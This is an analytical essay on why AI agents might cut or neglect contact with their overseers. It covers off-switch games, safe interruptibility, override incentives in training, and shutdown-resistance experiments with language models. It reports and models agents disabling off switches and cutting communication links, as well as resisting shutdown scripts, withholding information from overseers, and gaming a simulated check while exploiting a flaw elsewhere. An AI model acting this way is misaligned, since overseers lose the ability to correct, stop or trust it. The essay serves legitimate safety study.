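These timers can also count a user as absent who is still there. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a Cursor user reported that the limit could expire while someone was still typing an answer, which the software then discarded. The agent did nothing to cause this.

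### Browsers and the unreachable revocation server

In a well-documented case from web security, anyone who could block a safety check could defeat it. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. A thief who copies the secret half of the key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires, and for many years certificates could last a year or more, so the authority can revoke a certificate early. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the authority's server whether the certificate is still good.

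Browser makers had to decide what to do when the server didn't answer. Most chose to accept the certificate, a policy engineers call soft-fail. This looked sensible because servers usually fail for innocent reasons and authorities revoke few certificates. But a thief who wants to use a stolen key generally has to control part of the network between the victim and the bank, such as a café's wireless network, and from there he can also block the browser's query to the authority. The check therefore worked only when nobody was attacking. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, compared soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

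In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that an attacker could get browsers to accept the certificate without blocking the query, by answering it with the protocol's "try later" message, which carries no signature. The attacker was in effect faking an outage rather than cutting off contact with the authority.

Soft-fail works like a freezing rule when a revocation is pending. If the server is unreachable, the certificate keeps the trust it already had but gains no new powers, so blocking the server helps only someone whose certificate the authority has revoked. The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, fits this pattern. The intruder obtained a false certificate for Google's sites, and attackers used it against people in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT later found about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all Iranian, in DigiNotar's records of status queries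 for that certificate. The attackers had evidently let those queries through. They had nothing to gain from blocking them until DigiNotar revoked the certificate in late August.

The obvious remedy was hard-fail, under which the browser refuses to connect unless it gets an answer. Browser makers resisted it because a fault at one authority's server would have cut off every site that relied on that authority, and an attacker could have done the same by overloading the server. Many hotel and airport networks also block all other traffic until the guest logs in, so a strict browser might be unable to check the login page's own certificate. The queries also slowed browsing and revealed to the authority which sites people visited. In 2012 Chrome dropped routine online checks in favour of a list of revoked certificates that Google sends out with updates. The list covers only some revocations, but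 an attacker has to block the updates to defeat it, which is harder than blocking one query.

*Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) proposed another solution, certificates that last only a few days and that websites replace automatically. To withdraw trust, the authority stops issuing replacements. Under soft-fail, a thief could keep a certificate trusted by blocking the authority, but blocking it doesn't help him here because the certificate expires anyway. Such a certificate is an expiring permission, which lapses after a set time unless the overseer renews it.

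The industry has partly adopted this approach. In 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, exempted short-lived certificates from the requirement to support revocation checks and made OCSP optional. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, shut down its OCSP service in 2025 and now offers certificates that last about six days. Sites have to opt in to these, and most certificates still last much longer, although the Forum is reducing the maximum lifetime in stages to 47 days by 2029.

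Even if a certificate has a short lifetime, a thief can use the stolen key until it expires. Sites also still depend on the authority and would fail if it stayed offline long enough. But a site can request its next certificate days before it needs it and keep trying, while a browser making a strict check needs an answer before it can load the page. This slack made expiry more practical than hard-fail. The thief also can't alter the expiry date, because the authority has signed it and the browser checks it against its own clock. An expiring permission for an AI agent would need the same protection, because an agent that could renew the permission itself or set the clock would have no need to block the overseer.

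## What off-switch results say about cutting contact

The formula for net gain assumes a value for an hour in contact. That value depends largely on whether the agent benefits from the overseer's decisions, which researchers have studied using simplified games in which a machine can accept or avoid human control. In these games, the same widening rule can give one agent good reason to stay in contact and another good reason to cut it.

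### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the basic model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and it moves first. It can act without consulting the human, which is worth U to both of them, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0. A rational human allows the action only if U isn't negative.

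At the water plant, the action is raising the dose, and the engineer has the human's role. The robot's first option covers anything that bypasses oversight, such as disabling an off switch or, under a widening rule, cutting the telephone line. Under a freezing rule, cutting the line instead keeps the dose the same, as if the agent had switched itself off. The game's choice between acting and waiting therefore matches the choice between cutting and keeping contact only if the rule widens permissions.

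An agent that acts at once can expect E[U], the average value of the action. If that average is negative, it does better to switch itself off, so without the engineer it can expect max(E[U], 0). If it waits, the engineer replaces every negative U with 0, and it can expect E[max(U, 0)]. The difference is what the agent gains by waiting:

Value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the higher dose is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the engineer stops the dose on the nights when it would do harm. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting, which equals the expected harm she prevents.

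This value can't be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. They prove that the value is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even an agent that is 99% sure of the dose can expect to gain by asking, if asking is free and the engineer is always right.

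The agent still prefers asking to cutting contact when genuine outages are possible. Suppose the engineer is unreachable with probability m whatever the agent does. An agent that asks first gets 6 if she answers and, under the widening rule, 2 if she doesn't, so asking is worth 6 − 4m on average. With m at 5%, that is 5.8, compared with 2 for cutting contact.

The result holds only if the engineer's answers depend on U. If lightning, rather than the engineer, stopped the dose on 40% of nights, whether good or bad, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 from acting. An agent that believes its overseer's interventions are similarly unrelated to U has no reason to wait for her.

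### Slow and mistaken overseers

The agent prefers to act if waiting costs it more than 4, because 6 minus the cost is then less than 2. Whether a slow engineer imposes such a cost depends on the trigger. Suppose each minute of delay costs 0.1. An agent that could bypass her immediately would prefer to do so if she took more than forty minutes to answer.

With a fifteen-minute limit on replies, however, an engineer's slowness alone never makes cutting the line the better choice. If she takes longer than that, she counts as absent anyway, so an agent that asks and gets no reply ends up in the same position as if it had cut the line. If the rule instead requires the link itself to have been down for fifteen minutes, her silence alone gains the agent nothing, while cutting the line is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The agent then does better to cut the line if it expects her to take more than fifty-five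 minutes to reply.

Mistakes also reduce the value of waiting. If the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the dose is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. This falls below 2 once she is wrong more than 40% of the time. The losses from delay and error add up, so if she is wrong 20% of the time, the agent prefers to act once delay reduces the value of waiting by more than 2.

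If the engineer never approves a harmful dose but wrongly refuses more than two-thirds of the good ones, acting becomes more attractive than waiting. If she approves every good dose and some harmful ones, acting never becomes more attractive, because waiting would still be worth 2 even if she approved everything. A careless overseer therefore gives this agent less reason to cut contact than an overcautious one does, although the careless one protects the town less.

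The agent's confidence matters as much as the engineer's accuracy. In the table, the stakes stay at +10 and −10, and only the probability that the higher dose will help changes.

| Probability that the dose helps | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Highest waiting cost the agent accepts | Highest error rate the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
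| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the agent prefers to wait only if the engineer is wrong less often than the agent would be by acting. An agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting, so even a slight delay or chance that the engineer is mistaken makes it prefer to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is a best choice for a robot with no uncertainty about U only if the human is perfectly rational. They don't think unwillingness to wait is always a fault, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

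"The Off-Switch Game" also models a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The human lets the robot act with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human and a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, the engineer is wrong about 27% of the time when the action would gain or lose 10, and about 45% of the time when it would gain or lose 2. An agent that is 60% confident its action is good would wait for her when the stakes are 10 but would prefer to act without her when they are 2.

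"The Off-Switch Game" shows that when U is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the value of waiting is σ² times the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, minus the absolute value of μ times the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human's answers don't depend on U, the first term is zero and only the loss remains, as in the lightning case.

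A designer could try to secure deference, meaning that the agent waits for the overseer's decision and abides by it, by making the agent doubt itself more. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had many actions to choose from, because it had more trouble picking the right one to propose.

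The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that with another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it can, and then decide. At the water plant, the agent might run a jar test, trying different doses on small samples of river water. If the engineer is wrong 10% of the time, asking her is worth 5. If the jar test is wrong only 2% of the time, following it is worth 5.8. The agent has to abide by the engineer's answer while they are in contact. Under the widening rule, it therefore gains 0.8 by cutting the line and following the test, before subtracting whatever it loses by interfering. It could send her the test result instead, but that helps only if she gives the result enough weight.

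### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The agent and the human still want the same outcome, but each sees only part of the situation.

In their File Deletion example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to be legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Modern code is worth +5 on version 2.0 but −5 on 1.0, where it crashes the computer. Not running the code is worth 0.

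If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell from the question which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so the user approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The assistant's best policy is to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The user then knows that any question concerns modern code, and approves running it only on version 2.0. This yields (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The best policy therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant wants only what the user wants.

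Such an assistant would not necessarily want to lose contact. Without the user, its average payoff would be 1 from running legacy code and 0 for modern code, or 1/2 overall. Contact is worth 5/4 to it if it can choose when to ask. Under a widening rule, though, it is allowed to run code alone only when the user is absent. The table shows how this restriction affects the example.

| Arrangement | Legacy code | Modern code | Average |
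|---|---|---|---|
| In contact, approval required, assistant asks only about modern code | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Always out of contact, free to run code | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Widening rule, link cut only when the code is legacy | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| In contact, approval required, assistant can name the code type | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

On average, contact is worth more than absence. But whenever the assistant has legacy code, it gains 1 by cutting the link. If it cuts the link only then, it gets 7/4, the same as under the best policy when it is free to choose. The widening rule therefore gives an assistant that would reasonably decide not to ask a reason to interfere with contact, and interfering serves the user's own interests, at least as measured in the game. The incentive disappears once the assistant can tell the user which code it has, because asking about legacy code is then worth 1.5.

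Garber and colleagues also prove a general result about redundant observations, meaning those that add nothing about the situation to what the other side already observes. Always waiting is among the best policies if the agent's observations are redundant, and never waiting is among the best if the human's are. Neither side needs to know everything for this to hold. For example, an engineer who sees every sensor reading and also has news from upstream can safely make every decision. If the agent instead has all the readings and all the news, it has nothing to learn from her answers.

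### What changes to communication do

Garber and colleagues study a version of the off-switch game in which each side can send a message before the agent decides, and sending it doesn't itself change the payoffs. They show that adding possible messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, since both sides can ignore the new ones, but doesn't always make the agent defer more.

In one example, the agent can make three different observations. If it can't send any information, its best policy is always to wait, for a payoff of 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, its best policy is to wait after two of the observations and act alone after the third. The payoff rises to 9.75, but those two observations can be arbitrarily rare, so the agent may hardly ever wait. With three messages, it can report exactly what it saw, and always waiting is again among the best policies, for a payoff of 10.25.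 Partially improving a communication link may therefore make the agent defer less, even though fully improving it would restore deference.

In another example, the human loses the ability to send the agent a message. When the human can send a single bit, the agent waits in 40% of cases, acts alone in 20% and switches itself off in 40%. Without that bit, it waits in 20%, never acts alone and switches itself off in 80%, and the payoff falls from 1.3 to 1. The agent defers less because it has become more cautious, so a fall in deference doesn't always mean that an agent has taken more control.

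These propositions compare communication channels that a designer might build. In the game, a request always reaches the human and the agent can't damage the channel. If the agent is already free to act or ask, it gains nothing by breaking the channel, because it could choose not to use it. The propositions therefore don't show that agents have a reason to cause outages. That reason comes from the rule that widens an agent's permissions when its overseer is absent.

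One result shows that an agent could have an incentive to keep a human less informed even when it shares her goal. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the human is rational but doesn't consider why the agent chose to ask, and giving her better information lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. With the better information, she refuses a kind of case that is bad on average, although the agent would have asked about it only when it was good. With less detail, she can't distinguish that kind from a better one and approves both. At the water plant, the agent might leave a sensor reading out of a report even though the line works perfectly.

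### When more autonomy doesn't hurt the overseer

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch model to a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent plays, its action goes ahead whatever the human does. Overman and Bayati deliberately left out a forced override to study what would lead an agent to accept oversight voluntarily.

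They prove that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human doesn't lose. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, whenever one player alone changes its policy, a single quantity called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The human's payoff is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy. The second, the ask-burden assumption, is that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking.

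If playing makes the agent better off, the potential must have risen. By the second condition, the human's remainder hasn't fallen, so the human's total can't have fallen either. But suppose the questions themselves benefit the engineer by keeping her familiar with the plant. If the agent gains 1 by playing and she loses 3 in familiarity, she is worse off by 2 and the guarantee fails.

Giving both players the same reward satisfies both conditions. Overman and Bayati also show that if each player's reward departs from a shared one by at most κ per step, then when the agent gains by playing, the human loses at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 40. In their grid-world experiment, the penalty is 50 for a safety violation and 0.1 for a question, so the guarantee is weak even if each reward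 departs from the shared one by no more than the penalty for one question per step.

In that experiment, an agent trained on a safe map had to cross one with lava. The simulated human could recognise danger but knew nothing about the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a random safe move. With the shared reward, the two learned to use oversight near the lava and mostly do without it elsewhere, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. A second experiment used 144 tasks in which an assistant operates tools such as email and smart locks. Language models played both the agent and the human, so this experiment tested whether two models can learn to coordinate. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

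The theorem doesn't cover cutting contact, because it holds the human's policy fixed while the agent changes its own choice, and an agent that cuts contact prevents the human from overseeing at all. The agent's payoff includes a remainder that depends on the human's policy, and the proof works because this remainder stays the same. By cutting contact, the agent could raise this remainder without raising anything that the human shares. If the agent's and the engineer's rewards were identical, she would still be protected, since the agent could gain only if she did. If their rewards were merely similar, an outage could benefit the agent and harm her.

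### Agents that treat their goal as settled

Clark starts from the agent in the last row of the confidence table. *The Veto Variable* argues that, for nearly any goal this agent might have, it can expect to achieve less of it if a human is ready to overrule it. Suppose the agent would achieve X without intervention, and an intervention would reduce that by L. If the probability of intervention is v, the agent can expect to achieve X − vL. With L fixed, a lower v is always better for the agent.

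The argument covers only settled agents, which see no corrective value in human intervention. An agent can be certain of its goal without being settled, because it may still make mistakes that a human could catch. Suppose an agent at the water plant is certain that it should keep the water clear but miscalculates the dose on one night in ten. A correct dose is worth 10, a wrong one −10 and a refused one 0, so acting alone is worth 8 on average. If the engineer catches half the wrong doses and approves all the right ones, staying in contact is worth 8.5. The agent therefore has a selfish reason to stay in contact, as long as she wrongly refuses fewer than about 5.6% of the correct doses.

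Clark also assumes that the agent has complete and consistent preferences and maximises expected value. The argument therefore doesn't cover an agent that can't rank some outcomes against each other, and Thornley's proposal for agents that accept shutdown relies on such gaps. The human's readiness to intervene must also vary while everything else humans provide stays the same, since an agent may depend on them for electricity and repairs. Clark notes, however, that the agent depends on people in general. An agent that locks out a few overseers may lose very little support.

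A benevolent goal doesn't necessarily remove the problem. An agent that cares about the welfare of a whole population may be able to serve it by neutralising the few people who can overrule the agent, even though it couldn't do so by destroying the population. Suppose the water plant supplies ten thousand people and the agent values their welfare equally. If cutting off the engineer harms only her, a small gain in water quality for everyone could outweigh that harm, because her welfare is one ten-thousandth of the total. Clark accepts that this reasoning fails if the agent's goal forbids bypassing any overseer, or if losing accountable control counts as a harm to everyone governed.

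An agent can also reduce intervention honestly. An engineer who has watched it choose good doses for a year, with full access to the records, may reasonably stop objecting. Clark calls this trust and contrasts it with capture, in which the overseer intervenes less because the agent has degraded their information or options. Both look the same in a count of refusals. Delaying messages until nobody can answer them would be capture, while disabling the link goes further and removes the overseer's ability to intervene.

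The paper establishes the direction of an incentive but not its size, and Clark states that direction alone doesn't predict what an agent will do. Whether real systems hold settled goals is disputed, and nobody has tested whether they regard their own competence as settled. Clark reports a pre-registered test of a narrower question, whether current systems can derive the argument's conclusion from its premises alone. A system could pass that test without having a settled goal, just as a student can follow an argument for a view she doesn't hold.

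Clark and "The Off-Switch Game" both conclude that an agent unsure of its goals should prefer to defer to the human if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough.

### Which agents a widening rule would tempt

At the plant, with stakes of +10 and −10, a confident agent gains from the engineer's absence if her error rate plus a tenth of the extra loss from waiting for her exceeds its own chance of being wrong. The gain must also outweigh the effort and risk of interfering. Under the widening rule, an agent that is 60% sure of the dose, shares the engineer's goal and gets prompt, mostly correct answers would stay in contact with her. An agent that is 95% sure would have some incentive to cut contact with an engineer who is wrong one time in ten.

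An agent whose goal differs from its overseer's is more easily tempted to cut contact, because it judges her answers by its own standard. Suppose it cares only about clear water, while she also cares about taste and refuses some doses for that reason. The agent counts those refusals as mistakes, even though they are correct by her standard. If it is 80% sure that a dose will clear the water, and her answers go against clear water 25% of the time, it does better without her. More accurate judgment wouldn't help her reduce this temptation. She could do so only by giving in on taste.

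An agent that shares its overseer's goal can still be tempted to cut contact on nights when it knows something important that it can't convey over the link or that she won't take into account. The temptation may also grow over time. After hundreds of answers, the agent may predict her decisions so well that it expects to learn little from the next one, while waiting for her still causes delay and she still makes occasional mistakes.

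In the example, letting the agent act in the engineer's absence makes sense only if it is right more than half the time, and the case for doing so grows as it becomes more reliable. This creates a difficulty for the designer, because an agent that knows it is reliable gains less from her answers. At 95% confidence, emergency permission is worth 9 on a night when she can't be reached, while her advice is worth only 0.5 on a night when she is reachable.

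## How training could teach the behaviour, and what has been observed

The calculations so far describe an agent that weighs contact with its overseer against the overseer's absence and picks the better one. Training can produce the same behaviour in an agent that never makes the comparison. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, a scoring system gives it a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. If nights with an outage earn more reward, the algorithm will reinforce whatever the agent did that made outages more common, even if the agent had no reason for doing it.

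### A habit without a plan

Suppose a company trains the water plant's agent on simulated muddy nights under the widening rule and rewards it for clear water. On 2% of the nights, the agent happens to restart the modem first, perhaps because the manuals it learned from begin most repairs that way. The restart usually keeps the link down long enough for the agent's permissions to widen. With the numbers from the first example, the agent earns 8.8 on average on nights with a restart, after subtracting the 1 it loses by interfering, and 6.2 on other nights.

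A policy gradient, one of the simplest training methods, adjusts the log-odds of each action. If p is the current chance of a restart and η is the step size, one night of training changes the log-odds of a restart by this much on average:

η × p(1 − p) × (8.8 − 6.2)

With η at 0.1, about 270 nights of training raise the chance of a restart from 2% to 90%. The agent never needs to predict that a restart will make the engineer unreachable, or know that she exists.

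Storms also cause outages, and the algorithm gives credit to whatever the agent did before those too. If the agent washed the filters shortly before lightning cut the line, it becomes slightly more likely to wash them again. Over many nights this credit averages out, because the agent washes the filters just as often before nights when the line holds. The restart keeps its credit because it changes the chance of an outage.

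A penalty affects this process only if it changes the reward during training. If the simulation catches one restart in five and subtracts 5 from the reward each time, nights with a restart still average 7.8, so the habit grows, though more slowly.

If the agent initially restarts the modem on only one night in a thousand, the same training takes nearly 4,000 nights, and if it never does so, the habit can't begin. Experiments with language models suggest that real training may be even less likely to learn a rare action. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), researchers rewarded models for outcomes and measured how readily they switched away from a familiar action after it failed. When switching led to more reward and the models already did it sometimes, they learned to do it more. But reinforcement learning made switching even rarer when the researchers had made it rare in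 the earlier training data.

This suggests that training would teach an agent to neglect a broken link more easily than to break one. Suppose that when a storm cuts the line at night, the agent repairs it at once half the time and leaves it until morning the other half. If a night in contact earns a reward of 6 and a night of absence earns 10, the same algorithm needs only about 33 such nights to raise the chance of leaving the line broken to 90%. An untrained agent is often slow, so the algorithm would have many slow repairs to reward, and many late requests too. Neither habit would look like sabotage, and the agent's written reasoning might never mention the overseer.

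### Why some learning rules ignore interruptions

Researchers began studying a related problem before language models became agents. If a human keeps interrupting a robot while it learns, the robot may learn to avoid the human. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

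Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, as if it had decided to stop, rather than as a fact about the world, like rain, that a good learner should take into account. They define an interruption by a function that picks the situations in which to interrupt, a probability that the interruption takes effect, and the behaviour imposed while it lasts. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any such situations and imposed behaviour, it can still learn to act as well as the best agent that nobody will ever interrupt again, under some schedule of interruptions whose probability rises towards 1. The probability can't start at 1 in every case, because an agent that someone always stops at the same point may never find out what lies beyond it.

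Whether an agent meets this definition depends on a small detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards the reward r just received plus a discounted estimate for the next situation s′. They differ in that second part:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

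Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

If a human forces the agent to stop at the next step, Sarsa includes the value of stopping in its estimate. Q-learning uses the value of the best action the agent could have taken, so the interruption does not affect its estimate.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their counterexample for Sarsa has two places. In the first, the agent can earn 0.9 a step by staying, or 1 by moving to the second. There it can earn 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, always going for the 1 is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If the agent is interrupted in the second place at least half the time, going there is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay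 where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still goes to the second place. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When it updates its estimate after an interruption, it uses an action drawn from its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the one the human imposed.

### Overrides and the search for looser constraints

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this work from interruptions to any case in which the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. Its model adds a function to the usual description of a learning problem that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the situation and the agent's policy. The function can represent a human override, a ban on certain actions, or an overseer who inspects the agent before letting it proceed.

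Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which training might teach an agent to get around controls on its actions. The agent may learn to behave so that the control doesn't activate, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector. Or it may learn to steer towards situations where the controls are looser, by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. They call the second an adversarial state incentive. If an agent's permissions widen when its overseer is absent, the overseer's absence is a situation with looser controls.

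They tested four learning methods in small simulated worlds. In one, an overseer could freeze the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. In a third, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw for one extra point. An overseer ran the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act for real. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the overseer forced it to abort, at a loss of 3 points. Chance reversed the agent's choice 10% of the time. The last column follows from the rewards in this third world.

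| Learning method | What it learns from | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Average reward under the simulated check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available next | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action actually carried out next | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of a whole policy | Yes | No | 2.7 |

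An honest agent would have scored 1.8 on average in the third environment. The evolution strategies beat that score by completing the task properly in simulation and exploiting the flaw outside it. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw everywhere and kept getting caught. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two are the best for an overseer, despite their low scores, because they make the flaw easy to see.

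Q-learning ignores overrides, which keeps it away from the off switch but also keeps it from learning that whisky ruins its later moves. Langlois and Everitt explain that a designer can get both results right by choosing how to record each kind of intervention. Q-learning learns to avoid the stumble if the training data record the move the agent chose, because the stumble then counts as part of the environment, but not if they record the move the whisky produced.

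The same choice arises at the water plant. Suppose an hour is worth 10 with the higher dose and 2 without it, and the engineer refuses half the requests at random. If the training data record a refused attempt as "hold the dose", Q-learning estimates the value of "raise the dose" only from approved attempts. It then values an hour in contact at 10, the same as an hour of absence, so the agent has no incentive to lose contact. If the data instead record the attempt as "raise the dose" and show the dose unchanged, the refusals lower the estimate to 6. An hour of absence is then valued 4 higher than an hour in contact, and the agent will learn to seek absence. Much approval software returns an error message to the agent, which resembles the second case.

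These results offer limited reassurance about agents built on language models. The proofs for Q-learning assume a finite world in which the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for good policies are easy to make safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt later showed that an agent trained to maximise the reward it actually receives responds to overrides. Training that scores a language model on the outcome of a whole episode is probably closer to those methods than to Q-learning, though neither team tested a language model.

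A safely interruptible agent also has no particular reason to maintain the link to its overseer. It acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so losing a link that would have carried a stop order doesn't change its plans. It won't cut the link to avoid the order, but it may not repair a broken link either. Orseau and Armstrong identified a related gap with interruptions that the agent can foresee, such as one at 2 a.m. every night for an hour. The designer wants the agent to prepare for such an interruption without resisting it, and they thought this might need a completely different solution.

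### Shutdown experiments with language models

Most of the evidence from language models comes from shutdown tests. These tests are relevant to an agent's incentive to avoid an order to stop, but not to the incentive created by the extra permissions it would gain in its overseer's absence.

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

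In that version, the models had been told to finish the problems but not to accept shutdown. When the user's message told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With a clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when the researchers added that this instruction took priority over any other.

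DeepMind's interpretability team attributed the behaviour to unclear instructions. As Thorstad reports, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team also told them that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to fetch problems. It stayed at zero when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. When the shutdown request arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, every model complied. The team also found that the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often included the question of whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

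A small replication supports both sets of findings. BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, published a one-week project that tested OpenAI's o4-mini using Palisade's public code, with 100 runs per condition. When the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the standing text that developers place before a user's messages), the model resisted in about 15% of runs. Palisade had measured 23.4% in the same condition, with ten times as many runs. With DeepMind's clearer wording, o4-mini never resisted, although with only 100 runs the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

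Thorstad gives four reasons not to read too much into Palisade's results. The task involved no serious harm, it was a single study of a single task, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, and clearer instructions could remove it. The third reason looks weaker because o4-mini also resisted in a fair share of runs despite an instruction to comply. The fourth is stronger, but clearer instructions help most when the designer has anticipated the behaviour. DeepMind's instructions named the shutdown and explained what to do about it. A plant's instructions might forbid the agent to cut the line but not mention a late request or a slow repair.

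The dispute is largely about whether the models wanted to survive or to finish their work. This matters less for a widening rule, because caring about its task is enough to give an agent the incentive. A model that disables a shutdown script to answer more maths problems has acted against oversight because doing so helped with its task. Still, if models do this mainly when they misread what the user wants, a clear rule about contact might prevent most cases.

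### Newer models and more realistic tasks

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in more varied settings. The team includes Thornley, whose theorem about shutdown buttons came up earlier. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one at a chosen point, inserted a shutdown request and asked the model under test to respond. They used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and real conversations between developers and coding agents. They tested each model with six wordings of the request at ten positions in every recording, which produced 63,000 responses in total.

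The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its overseer. It failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer conversations. The team also sent the same requests as plain text, which the model had no way to check. In a third test, they hid a request to stop in files and query results that the model read while working. The right response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

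| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

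Some apparent resistance is therefore doubt about who sent the message. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of the signed ones, which it could check. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, whether or not the request was signed. Each signed request also included a reminder about the check, and the two conditions differed in other ways, so the signature may not explain the whole difference. The low rate for Grok 4.6 doesn't show that xAI fixed the problem in Grok 4, because Palisade's test was so different.

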